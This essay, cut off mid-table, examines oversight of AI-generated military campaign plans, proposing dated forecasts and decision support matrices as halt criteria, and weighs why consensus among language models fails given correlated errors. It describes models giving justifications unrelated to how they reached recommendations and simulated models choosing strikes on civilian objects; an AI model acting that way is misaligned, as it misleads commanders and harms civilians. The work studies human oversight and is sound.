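# Decision points, branches and sequels as halt criteria for AI-generated campaign plans

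## AI planners and the plans they write

A campaign plan is a plan for a series of related military operations meant to reach a strategic objective within a given time and area. A commander and staff officers write it, though armed forces have recently begun to give parts of the work to AI. Officers can still read and judge the options that today's software drafts, but a future AI planner may propose whole campaigns that no commander can understand or check. One suggested safeguard is to have the planner predict what people should observe, and by when, and to review or stop the operation if events turn out differently. Whether this safeguard is sensible depends a good deal on what campaign plans contain and how much of them AI writes. As of late 2026, AI writes less of them than the past year's news coverage might suggest.

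### How a headquarters makes a plan

Campaign planning is done at senior headquarters. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) concentrates on the combatant commands, which each run American forces in one region or one function, such as space, and on the joint headquarters just below them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) is the most useful guide to the planning work itself. The commander sets priorities, decides how much risk to accept, chooses the plan and is accountable for it. The staff does the detailed work of estimating what the enemy can do, what the force needs, how quickly it can arrive and how to keep it supplied.

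The finished plan sets out the phases of the operation, the main and supporting efforts in each, the missions of subordinate commands, the forces required and the arrangements for supply and command. A large table, the synchronisation matrix, lines up the actions of the different parts of the force. The plan is also a causal argument that taking these actions in this order will achieve the objective against an enemy who is trying to prevent it. In NATO's scheme, actions produce effects, effects help to bring about "decisive conditions", and those conditions lead to the objective.

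After analysing the mission, the staff drafts several courses of action, which are candidate ways of carrying it out. NATO requires each draft to accomplish the mission and to be feasible with the time, space and resources available. Its likely gains must justify the likely losses and the resources used. It must also state who, what, when, where and why, and differ substantially from the other drafts. The staff repairs or drops any draft that fails one of these five tests.

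Officers next wargame a course of action in cycles of friendly action, enemy reaction and counteraction, stopping after each cycle to assess what would probably have happened. Ideally, they test every option against both the most likely and the most dangerous thing the enemy could do. NATO says the results "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action but indicate risks and opportunities. It considers the main value of wargaming to be that it helps the commander and staff visualise how the operation might run.

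The staff then compares the surviving options against criteria the commander has set, and recommends one. The commander can accept it, amend it, merge it with another or have the staff develop a new one. NATO adds that the commander "should explain the rationale for the decision", including the risks accepted. In this process the explanation takes almost no extra work, because the people in the room have spent days arguing about the plan and know the reasons for it. When software delivers a finished course of action, the staff skips those arguments and doesn't gain the understanding that came from them.

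The attraction of such software is that it saves time at higher headquarters, which leaves more for the people who have to carry out the orders. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO's rule of thumb is that each should take no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision, so that the levels below can plan too.

### What AI contributes in late 2026

People use "AI planning" to refer to three products. A target list names and ranks things to strike. A tactical recommendation matches forces to one problem over the next minutes or hours, for example by pairing a particular weapon with a particular aircraft and assigning a second aircraft in support. A campaign plan arranges weeks of operations by many forces, based on an argument about what those operations will cause. An analyst can check a target list entry by entry, and an experienced officer can judge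 a tactical recommendation in one sitting. Nobody can tell whether a campaign plan is right just by reading it, because so much depends on what the enemy does weeks into the campaign. Most of the public evidence about AI concerns target lists and tactical recommendations.

Thunderforge is the main attempt at AI planning at the campaign level. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office to Silicon Valley, picked Scale AI to build the prototype with Anduril and Microsoft. The unit's description, quoted in Defense One (2025), lists large language models, AI-driven simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming". The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and DefenseScoop (2025) gave the intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic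 assessment. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) surveys American contracts of this kind and separates systems that organise battlefield information from systems that propose courses of action. It puts Thunderforge in the second group because its makers want it to draft operation plans and orders and to wargame the options automatically.

Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use the project's work in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, a tabletop contest against a simulated enemy. All of these are statements of purpose and give no evidence of how good the plans are.

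Other efforts are at a similar stage. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a four-day meeting the command held in November 2025 on how AI could make its planning faster and more agile. In July 2026 the US Army took a test platform called COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, to a large exercise in California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes compressing planning "from days or hours to seconds" as the aim of an experimental design, but gives no measurement.

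### The DASH experiments

The available measurements come from the tactical level. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which compared industry software with human battle managers. The figures people usually quote come from two of these experiments, which should be considered separately because their tasks differed.

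DASH 2 concerned what the Air Force calls matching effectors, which Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, explains as deciding which available weapon system to use against a target. The U.S. Department of War reported recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The department's only general claim about validity was that the software was about as accurate as the humans. In one case, it said, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%.

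Officials have given very different figures for how much faster the machines were. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed-up at 16 times in remarks that Collins quotes, while Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that it was about 400 times. General Claude was more cautious than Ohlund about quality, saying that not all the machine-made plans would have worked and that he expected humans to go on checking them for the foreseeable future. Ohlund said that nobody observed any hallucinations in the experiments, but the TWZ headline *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* suggests otherwise.

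DASH 3 asked for fuller courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel competed with the software on invented problems, one of which was to protect a disabled Navy vessel that had gone adrift. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* has the machines producing options in under a minute and "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", with 97% of the best system's options viable and tactically valid. The humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options passed. (The two speed claims do not quite fit together, since going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%.)

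Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the answers itself and that "at least one" of the algorithms beat the humans on number of options, speed and errors. The famous comparison therefore sets the best algorithm against the ordinary human, and the service that judged the contest also sponsored it. The 48% pass rate for trained personnel is also low enough to raise questions about the conditions they worked under. I still take the result seriously as evidence that software can handle fuel, timing, routes and the grouping of aircraft quickly and mostly correctly, but it is not evidence about causal arguments that run for a month.

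### Operation Epic Fury

The best-known use of AI in a real campaign is in Operation Epic Fury, which the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners worked with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers satellite imagery, sensor data and other material into one interface. Anthropic's language model, Claude, is available through the platform.

Accounts of what Claude did for US Central Command conflict. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Washington Post in writing that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets. The Soufan Center (2026) inferred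 that it was "highly likely" that analysts used Claude for patterns and guidance. Defense One (2026) also reported, from military statements, that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, but the number of targets struck is not the number an AI system proposed.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools cut processes that used to take hours and sometimes days to seconds, and that humans make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to DefenseScoop, he did not identify the tools.

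None of this amounts to AI writing the campaign plan. In the targeting process Defense One describes, following the journalist Shashank Joshi, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, specialists match weapons to them, a lawyer advises, and the plans directorate then turns the database into a war plan. A target list lacks the part of a campaign plan that connects the targets to the aims of the war. Joshi complained that the system offers "operational excellence" without this "causal mechanism".

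### Opaque plans

A plan is opaque when people can read and carry out its orders but the commander and staff cannot follow or verify the reasons for them. Plans can become opaque in several ways, which require different remedies.

Length is the most common reason a person can't check a plan, and it is already a problem for targets and tactical options. An officer could follow any one of the 300 answers to a DASH 2 problem, but hardly all of them in the hour it took to produce them. Central Command had struck more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and somebody had to vouch for each. One was a girls' school in Minab, where a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that targeting had outrun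 the staff's ability to validate its data. The known error was in an old database entry, so the case shows the harm an unchecked entry can do, but not that an AI system chose the school. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

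A short plan can also be opaque if the reasons given for it are not the real ones. An airman cited by Collins said the DASH software gave reasons for its rankings in most cases. But a language model generates a justification as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the justification describes what produced the recommendation. A staff might also miss a model's tendencies. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, in which LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates are dated, but a staff holding a single plan from either model could not have detected that tendency from the plan alone. Today's language models still can give justifications that don't reflect how they reached a recommendation, but whether this has misled a headquarters in a real operation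 is not publicly known.

The remaining possibility, a plan whose true reasons exceed human understanding, is a projection. The DASH 3 evaluators could mark the machines' answers, so they could still understand them. A much stronger planner might base an order on the combined result of many thousands of simulated campaigns, with no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Something similar already happens in chess, where programs play moves whose purpose even grandmasters struggle to find. Unlike a commander, who fights a campaign only once, chess players can replay the game afterwards.

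More staff and more time would solve the problem only for plans that are merely long. An officer puzzled by an order will often be unable to tell whether it came from one of these plans or from one of the other kinds.

### The port

In a hypothetical example, a coalition has 30 days to reopen a port. Its AI planner produces a campaign plan, and most of it looks sensible to the staff, but an order to move the supply base on day 3 stands out. The existing base is working and nobody is threatening it. The move will tie up trucks that would otherwise bring fuel and ammunition forward.

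NATO's doctrine includes a worked example about moving a supply base. The commander moves when the alternative site is ready, the host nation can protect it, the commander has the authority to move, and a serious threat of ground attack has degraded the old base for more than two weeks. Any officer can see why those facts would justify the move. In the port example, by contrast, the staff can confirm that the new site is ready and the roads will bear the traffic, but not that moving is wise. The planner's stated reason, that the new site will shorten deliveries in the final week, rests on more simulated campaigns than the staff could examine before day 3. That reason might be sound, it might have little to do with why the planner chose the move, or it might be a small part of a rationale the staff could not understand even with a year to study it.

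The commander could refuse the order and perhaps lose the advantage that would have opened the port on time. He could also obey it on trust, but then he could not give the rationale NATO expects of him, beyond saying that the software recommended it. Before the trucks leave, he can also ask for a statement of what the staff should see in the following days if the move is right.

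## The argument for asking for predictions instead of explanations

The port commander's choice between refusing the order and obeying it on trust is a small version of a problem Hill and Blair (2025) describe in *Alien Oracles*. Andrew Hill holds a chair at the U.S. Army War College, and Dustin Blair is chief of fires at U.S. Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced AI to find strategies that beat human ones because it searches outside human habits and precedents, which also makes the strategies hard to understand. A commander who rejects such a plan may lose to an enemy who trusts his own AI, but if he accepts it, he risks lives on a plan he can't judge.

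Hill had earlier helped to organise a War College conference on the same question. According to Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, one expert there said software could print a proof that, given the information it had, no better plan exists, but the proof would be a search tree too big for any human to look through. Another participant asked when people should give up on understanding and "hit the I-believe button".

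The dilemma depends on the AI's strategies being better, and Hill and Blair's evidence for this comes from Go, chess and StarCraft. Those games have fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice rounds before it meets a serious opponent. War has no fixed rules and allows no such practice, so refusing an incomprehensible plan may give up less than they fear, at least until somebody shows that the advantage carries over to war.

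### Vicksburg

Hill and Blair's historical example is the American Civil War campaign against Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi. In the spring of 1863, Ulysses S. Grant crossed the river to attack the city from the rear. In their account, he abandoned his supply lines, against all the orthodoxy of the time, and his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat but followed orders. Grant went on to capture the city.

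The supply line is the weak point in this story. In *Grant's Vicksburg Supply Line*, Parker Hills traces the road that wagons took from the river landing at Grand Gulf as they followed the army inland, and he calls it a myth that Grant abandoned his base. Rubis and Ryan (2016) agree in an Army account, *Cutting loose with expeditionary logistics in the Vicksburg Campaign*. The troops took most of their food from the countryside, while escorted wagon trains brought ammunition, medical supplies, coffee and hardtack. The mistake is easy to make because Grant himself wrote in his memoirs two decades later that he had "cut loose" from his base.

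Sherman had doubts, but he could take them to Grant. On 9 May he warned that the road would jam if Grant tried to supply 50,000 men along it. Grant replied at once that he expected to bring up only what bread, coffee and salt he could, and that the country would have to supply the rest. Hills shows that Sherman then passed this reasoning on to one of his division commanders. The plan was bold but not opaque, because a sceptical officer could get the reasons for it by writing a letter.

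The letters support asking for predictions more than they support blind trust. Sherman forecast a jammed road, Grant forecast that the countryside would feed his men, and anyone could have checked who was right without deciding which of them was the better strategist. But the campaign also shows why it is difficult to hold a plan to its forecasts, because Grant changed the plan twice within a week. On 7 May he gave up a direct advance on Vicksburg and chose to march to the railway east of the city. On 12 May, after learning that Confederate reinforcements were arriving at Jackson, he turned his whole force towards that town. A list of dated predictions drawn up on 3 May would have been badly wrong by the middle of the month, even though the campaign was going well.

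Vicksburg is also a case picked because the bold plan worked. It can't tell a commander how often the Shermans are right.

### Six premises

A commander who asks for predictions doesn't have to settle beforehand whether he trusts the planner. He can start the operation, compare events with the forecasts, and stop if the two diverge. For that to be a responsible way of using an opaque plan, six things have to be true:

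1. A plan worth following rests on a model of the campaign that is good enough to forecast the plan's own course.
2. People can check those forecasts without understanding the plan.
3. Misses reveal a failing plan before the commitment is irreversible.
4. Stopping at that point costs less than continuing.
5. The commander will actually stop.
6. Neither the planner nor the enemy can make the criteria worthless.

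If all six hold, a plan can be worth trying on much weaker evidence. Suppose success is worth G, following a bad plan to the end means a loss of L, and refusing the plan gains and loses nothing. Following the plan on trust is worthwhile only if the probability that it is good exceeds L/(G + L). If halting early limits the loss to a smaller amount, l, the threshold falls to l/(G + l). When G and L are equal, a commander who follows the plan on trust needs more than a 50% chance that it is good. If halting early avoids three-quarters of the loss, a chance of just over 20% is enough.

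This arithmetic overstates the scheme's benefit because it assumes that the criteria catch every bad plan and never stop a good one. The benefit also depends heavily on the assumptions about people. If the commander won't stop, the loss is L again, and the forecasts serve only as a record of it.

The scheme combines ideas that were published separately. *Plans Are Predictions*, an essay by a Canadian Army officer, treats ordinary human plans as hypotheses about which actions will cause which effects, and says a plan fails when its predictions are wrong. An opinion piece in The Highland County Press argues that an AI system's authority to act should shrink automatically when conditions move outside those in which people validated the system. In the combined scheme, an AI planner states its predictions before the operation and loses authority over the operation when they are wrong.

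### Can a good plan forecast its own course?

The game-playing programs that make people hopeful about machine strategy also give a reason to doubt the first premise. Libratus, a poker program, beat champions partly with tactics that professionals had long criticized, such as varying its bets wildly. Such a program can win without predicting its opponent's next move, because it only needs a strategy that works whatever the opponent does.

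Game theorists express this as the best average result a player can guarantee, v = max_x min_y u(x, y), where x is the player's strategy, y is the opponent's and u is the player's average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability guarantees an average of zero. She doesn't need to predict what her opponent will play. If war resembles this game, an excellent plan might contain very few predictions.

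But the same player can forecast her results rather well. Against any opponent, she should win about a third of the rounds, lose about a third and draw the rest. If she has lost 150 rounds out of 300, something has gone wrong, and her opponent may have worked out how she picks. Similarly, a campaign planner might be unable to say which road the enemy will attack but still give a usable range for fuel consumption, truck losses or the time engineers will need to clear a channel.

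Such a planner's forecasts would often be minimums, because the value v is what a player gets against the best possible opponent, and a careless opponent allows her more. A milestone for such a plan should therefore read "at least this much fuel forward by day 10", and only a shortfall should count against the plan. Results far above the forecast are still worth examining, since an enemy who gives ground too easily may be preparing something.

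A Go program can also estimate its chance of winning from each position, and a programmer can check whether it wins 60% of the games in which it gave that figure. An AI campaign planner could report a chance of victory every morning, but the commander has only one campaign, so his staff can't check the figure in the same way. He needs forecasts of things they can count.

Countable forecasts are useful even when the plan looks bad by ordinary standards. A chess program sometimes gives up a piece for an advantage that appears many moves later, and a spectator who counts pieces would call that a blunder. If the program had forecast the loss, the spectator could at least tell that it was part of the plan. In the port example, the staff already know that moving the supply base will slow deliveries to the forward units. They need the planner to forecast how far deliveries will fall and on what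 day they will recover. The planner's stated reason for the move, shorter deliveries in the final week, is also a forecast, but the staff can't check it in time for it to help.

War is less predictable than chess. *Plans Are Predictions* cites a warning from Jim Storr, a British Army researcher, that planners fool themselves when they think they can tell which course of action an enemy will adopt. In the essay's example, an operation has three phases, each with a 75% chance of success and each dependent on the one before, so the chance that all three go as planned is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Even a planner with a perfectly accurate model would expect this plan to go off course more often than not. A planner's forecasts therefore have to include probabilities, and a single wrong forecast isn't enough reason to reject the planner.

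Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, makes a more basic objection to judging plans by their results, which is that the best available plan may still fail and one based on spurious correlations may succeed. Pfaff would rather ask whether the people and machines in a headquarters adapt well together, and treats changes of plan as normal rather than as signs of failure.

I think the point about failed plans matters less here than it would in an inquiry after the war, because a commander on day 9 is deciding whether to continue, not judging the planner. A plan that was the best bet on day 0 can be a poor one by then. The point about spurious success is harder to answer. A planner could get the first week right for bad reasons, particularly if the forecasts for that week were easy, so a run of correct forecasts should reassure a commander less than a run of wrong ones should worry him.

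The first premise holds if it claims only that a good planner can forecast rough quantities for its own side. Software that chose a plan by simulating thousands of campaigns must have estimated something about losses and supplies to compare them, and it can report those estimates. A language model that simply writes a plan may never have made such estimates. If so, it would produce its forecasts afterwards, just as it produces its reasons.

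### Explanations

Hill and Blair doubt that demanding a better explanation can work for the most creative plans, since the stated reasons may not be the real ones and a headquarters at war has little time to check. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to examine the system's logic.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, reaches a similar view from the study of autonomous weapons. Explanations mainly help the engineers who design and debug a system, while the soldier who uses it needs to know when it will work and when it won't. Wood compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, which a handler can learn to predict without a full explanation of their behaviour. The comparison is weaker for campaign plans, because a handler has months of practice with the animal, while a staff will see this plan only once. The staff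 also has to predict how the campaign will unfold, in addition to how the machine will behave.

Explanations do have one large advantage, which is that an officer can check their factual claims before the operation begins. Predictions are no help until they come due, and by then the operation is under way. If the planner's explanation for moving the supply base includes a claim that the fuel tanks at the old site are leaking, someone can go and look. An officer can often catch a false claim this way even when he can't tell whether the stated reason is the real one. I would therefore keep the explanation, but as a list of claims to check.

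Predictions also can't show that a plan is lawful. A plan that strikes civilian objects might meet every milestone on time, so a lawyer still has to read the orders.

### Agreement between independent AIs

Hill and Blair propose checking AIs against one another, using two gates that work at machine speed. In "calibration by consensus", several independently developed AIs analyse the same problem, and a recommendation reaches the commander only if their outputs agree. Hill and Blair model this on field artillery, where a mission goes ahead when separately calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. In "calibration by disagreement", a conflict between the AIs triggers human scrutiny. They compare this to the adjustment of fire, in which gunners expect the first rounds to miss and use the error to correct their aim.

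Two people who calculate a firing solution use the same well-tested physics, so a mismatch usually means that one of them made an error. Nobody has equations like that for a campaign. In the adjustment of fire, the observer compares where a shell lands with its target. This checks a prediction against an event, so it supports asking the planner for milestones better than it supports polling several planners.

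Consensus is informative only if the AIs tend to make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on the test, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

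Enlarging a panel of models helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. If the errors of each pair of N models have correlation ρ, averaging the models' answers is equivalent to averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between small models on numerical estimates. At that level, answers from 30 different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers, and adding more models would never bring the total to two.

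Even this can understate the risk of all the models being wrong together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

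Buying models from different companies doesn't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among models from a single provider. Leading models paired with freely downloadable ones correlated at 0.07. But the leading models were more accurate judges on that test, so a headquarters might have to get its independent second opinion from a weaker planner. That is not much use if humans already can't understand the plan. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern as models become more capable.

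Choosing models that differ more from one another may be a partial remedy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used data compression to measure how differently 38 models structure their text, then checked how often pairs of them failed together on separate tests. Their index of shared failure, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. This reduction is useful, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

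All of these tests have answer keys, and a campaign plan doesn't, so none of the percentages applies directly. Forecasting is a closer match. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three companies' models, all since replaced, to forecast 568 events and found that their errors correlated at 0.77. Much of that correlation could come from the way Spiro measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who picked numbers at random between 30% and 70% would show a correlation of about 0.95 if half the events happened. All three models also overestimated how often events would occur, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

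The problem may be even worse for strategy questions. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got Trendslop in Return* (Levina, 2026) reports that across thousands of business simulations, the leading models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the context. A consensus gate would have approved those strategies. It might also have rejected Grant's plan, because independent planners are least likely to converge on a plan that departs from all accepted practice.

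Disagreement is the more useful of the two gates. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a split vote is a good reason to check further, even though it doesn't show which model to believe. Comparing whole plans is a poor test, because two sound plans for the port could differ completely. It would be better to give a second AI the first one's plan and ask what will happen if the coalition follows it. The two AIs should agree on roughly how far deliveries will fall after day 3, and if they don't, the staff knows which number to watch.

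### Preferences built in beforehand

A third approach is to settle what the commander wants before the software starts planning. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that human approval of the final step comes too late, because the software has already narrowed the choice by positioning forces and ranking targets. Since requiring approval at every step would lose the software's speed advantage, they would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights inside the system. Their model treats the system's behaviour as a spectrum, with lasting matters such as intent and policy at low frequencies and quick reactions to local conditions at high ones. A weighting function preserves the low frequencies and strengthens or weakens the high ones according to the situation.

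Annett and Giordano describe this design but don't report a trial of it. If it worked, it would deal with a planner that pursues the wrong goal. Predictions might never expose that problem, because a plan can go exactly as forecast and still lead to an outcome the commander would have rejected. The design would help much less with a planner whose model of the world is wrong. For example, the coalition could write in a rule that forward units must never have less than three days of fuel, and the planner could follow it in every simulated campaign. But if it underestimates how long the trucks take on the new road, the units will run short anyway.

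## Decision points and the information a commander needs to decide

If the trucks in the port example take longer than the planner expects, somebody has to notice while the coalition can still respond. Armed forces already have tools for this, which link each decision a commander may face to the facts it depends on and the last moment it would be useful. But a staff normally builds these tools from its own understanding of the plan, and it understands an opaque plan much less well.

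### The terms

In NATO's doctrine, a decision point is an event, fixed in time or space, at which the staff expects the commander will need to make a decision. Examples include an enemy reserve passing a certain bridge and the last date on which ships can sail. The staff identifies these points during planning, so a surprise that forces a decision is not a decision point. A decision point usually leads to a branch, which is a prepared option for the current phase, or a sequel, which is a prepared option for the next phase.

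A commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) are the facts the commander needs to decide in time. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (Bolton and Prescott, 2024) explains that American joint doctrine divides them into two kinds. Priority intelligence requirements concern the enemy and the surroundings, such as which road the enemy reserve will take or whether a river is low enough to ford. Friendly force information requirements concern the commander's own side, such as how many bridging units are ready. NATO also includes essential elements of friendly information, but those are facts to hide from the enemy rather than to collect. The staff can propose CCIRs, but only the commander can approve them.

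Bolton and Prescott also recommend listing what the force needs to know about the host nation, a practice that grew out of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. At the port, this might include whether the local harbour pilots will turn up for work.

Intelligence officers break a broad question, such as "Where is the enemy reserve going?", into smaller ones that a particular patrol, drone or listening post can answer. They also choose named areas of interest, which are places to watch because activity there will help answer one of those smaller questions. If the reserve can reach the port by only two roads, watching a bridge on each might be enough.

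The decision support template and the decision support matrix bring all this together. The template is a map overlay. In Marine Corps University's training lesson *5-29 Decision Spt Tools*, it shows the decision points, the named areas of interest, the places where the force may want to strike, and lines marking how far each side should have moved by a given time. The matrix is the matching table. In another of the university's lessons, *2-19 DS Temp/Matrix*, it lists each decision point with the events expected there, the actions of both sides, and the named area of interest that supplies the information.

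### From the wargame to the matrix

Planners identify many decision points during the wargame. In NATO's procedure, a scribe on each team records any decision points, CCIRs, branches or sequels that the play has shown to be necessary at the end of each cycle of action, reaction and counteraction.

Boisselle's *Improving Flexibility, Command and Control With the Decision Support Matrix* describes the work in more detail, using the example of a battalion attacking an enemy behind a belt of obstacles. Boisselle was a brigade trainer at the National Training Center, the US Army's exercise ground in the Californian desert.

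The commander thinks he can break through at either the northern or the southern end of the belt, and he wants to know what obstacles are at each end and how many enemy weapons cover them. The staff makes each end a named area of interest and assigns it a main observer and a substitute. Before the wargame begins, the executive officer, who runs the staff, lists the decisions that this kind of attack usually requires, such as which flank to attack, when to send in the breaching force and whether to turn against a counterattack.

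The staff then fights the attack on the map. When they reach one of these decisions, the executive officer fills in a row of a blank matrix with the action, the enemy conditions, the friendly conditions, the location and the observer. Before the breach, for instance, smoke must blind two enemy platoons, fire must pin down an enemy company, and the engineers must have prepared the explosive charge that clears a lane through the mines. The executive officer questions the specialists about each condition. He has the engineer pick a safe place to prepare the charge, neither too early nor too late on the route, and asks the fire support officer who will observe the smoke.

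The staff also works backwards from the breach to find the latest time the commander can choose between north and south without disrupting the timing of the supporting actions. To make the template, officers plot the decisions on a map, along with where they expect the enemy to be at each hour.

Boisselle prefers the matrix to the template for a battalion or brigade that is short of time. The matrix fits on one page, and officers can clip it to their maps and correct it with a pen, whereas the template is one more crowded overlay to carry. The commander can mark some conditions as musts and will not take the action unless they are met. At the rehearsal, and again in battle, the executive officer announces that a decision point is close and summarises which conditions hold.

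The questioning is as useful as the finished page. When an engineer has to explain where he will prepare the charge, he and everyone listening learn how his work fits with the smoke and the assault.

### Moving a logistic base

NATO also uses its example of moving a supply base as its sample decision support matrix. The matrix begins with the question of when to move, then gives the information on an "if" side and the decision on a "then" side.

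The two weeks of threat to the old base are the intelligence requirement, and the other conditions are friendly force requirements. One of these, the readiness of the new site, includes an advance party, routes, communications, internal security and contracts. If all the conditions are met, the staff recommends the move.

The format makes officers write down what they are waiting for, but the example would be hard to use. NATO tells staffs to link each decision point to the earliest and latest times at which the commander must decide. The example gives neither time, and nobody can work them out because it doesn't include how long the move takes. The only figure is the two weeks, and it is unclear whether the two weeks must already have passed or the staff need only expect them. If they must have passed, a coalition with 30 days to open a port would be almost halfway through its campaign before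 anyone could recommend a move.

"High threat" and "capable and ready" are also matters of judgment. A commander who understands why the base matters can settle an argument about the wording, so this does little harm. It would do more harm in a criterion meant to bind a commander who doesn't understand the plan.

### The latest time to decide

A decision point is useful only if the warning comes early enough. The calculation is simple:

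slack = warning time − (reporting time + deciding time + acting time)

Suppose a patrol is watching a crossroads, and an enemy reserve needs 10 hours to travel from there to the objective. Reporting takes 1 hour, deciding takes 1 and acting takes 6, so the commander has 10 − 8 = 2 hours of slack. If the reserve passes the crossroads at 02:00, the report reaches him at 03:00, he decides by 04:00 and his troops are in place at 10:00. The enemy arrives at 12:00, so he can give the order no later than 06:00. With less than 8 hours of warning, this decision point is useless because the enemy will arrive before the troops are ready.

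The same sum gives the locations to mark on the map. If the reserve moves at a steady 10 kilometres an hour, the crossroads is 100 kilometres from the objective, and the patrol must watch a place at least 80 kilometres out. The commander must give the order by the time the reserve is 60 kilometres out, so the staff would draw the decision point there.

Two hours of slack can easily be lost. If the reserve travels 25% faster than the staff expected, it covers the distance in 8 hours, which uses up the slack. If a drone that passes every four hours replaces the patrol, the reserve may leave up to four hours before anyone sees it, and about half the time the delay will be longer than two hours. A commander who wants a second sighting before committing has to get it within the same two hours.

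Software that made the decision instantly would save only one of the eight hours, since the troops would still need six to move. Watching a place 20 kilometres further out would gain two hours, but the reserve may still have several roads to choose from at that point, so a sighting there would be weaker evidence of where it was going.

Deciding may also take longer than the commander would like. Bolton and Prescott point out that some decisions exceed his authority, so his staff must alert the higher headquarters when the conditions are met. Standing down a whole campaign would very likely be one of these decisions. If the higher headquarters took four hours to decide instead of one, the total in the example would rise to 11 hours and the order would come too late. Bolton and Prescott recommend preparing draft orders and changes of organisation in advance to reduce the time spent on paperwork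 after a decision.

Staffs can do the same calculation for the enemy's decisions. *Decision Point Tactics* (Slater, 2015) gives the example of an enemy brigade that probes three defended corridors and picks one about half an hour later. Its southern force would need 10 minutes to shift to the central corridor and another 15 to reach the northern one. A defender who wants to catch that force on the move to the centre has 10 minutes in total to report, decide and act, and so can use only what is already aimed and waiting.

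### A row for the port

For the port, suppose the forward units hold five days of fuel at dawn on day 3, when the move begins. The planner forecasts that deliveries will then cover only 60% of what the units burn, and will recover on day 7. The coalition requires stocks to stay at or above three days.

At that rate the stock shrinks by 0.4 of a day's fuel every day. It stands at 3.4 days at dawn on day 7 and, if deliveries haven't recovered, at 3.0 at dawn on day 8. The fallback is to resume deliveries from the old base. Suppose reporting takes half a day, deciding takes another half, and arranging the deliveries takes a day and a half. For deliveries to resume by dawn on day 8, the order must go out by dusk on day 6, and the observation it relies on must be made by dusk on day 5.

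The forecast recovery is therefore no use as a trigger, because it comes due on day 7, after the commander has had to decide. The staff needs an earlier sign. The recovery depends on each truck making two round trips a day on the new road, and that is impossible if a trip takes more than 12 hours. Convoys start using the road on day 4, so their times will be known that evening, a full day before the deadline. The row, turned on its side, might look like this:

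| Entry | Port example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should the forward units' fuel come from the new base or the old one? |
| Enemy and surroundings | Has damage, flooding or enemy fire restricted the bridge on the new road? |
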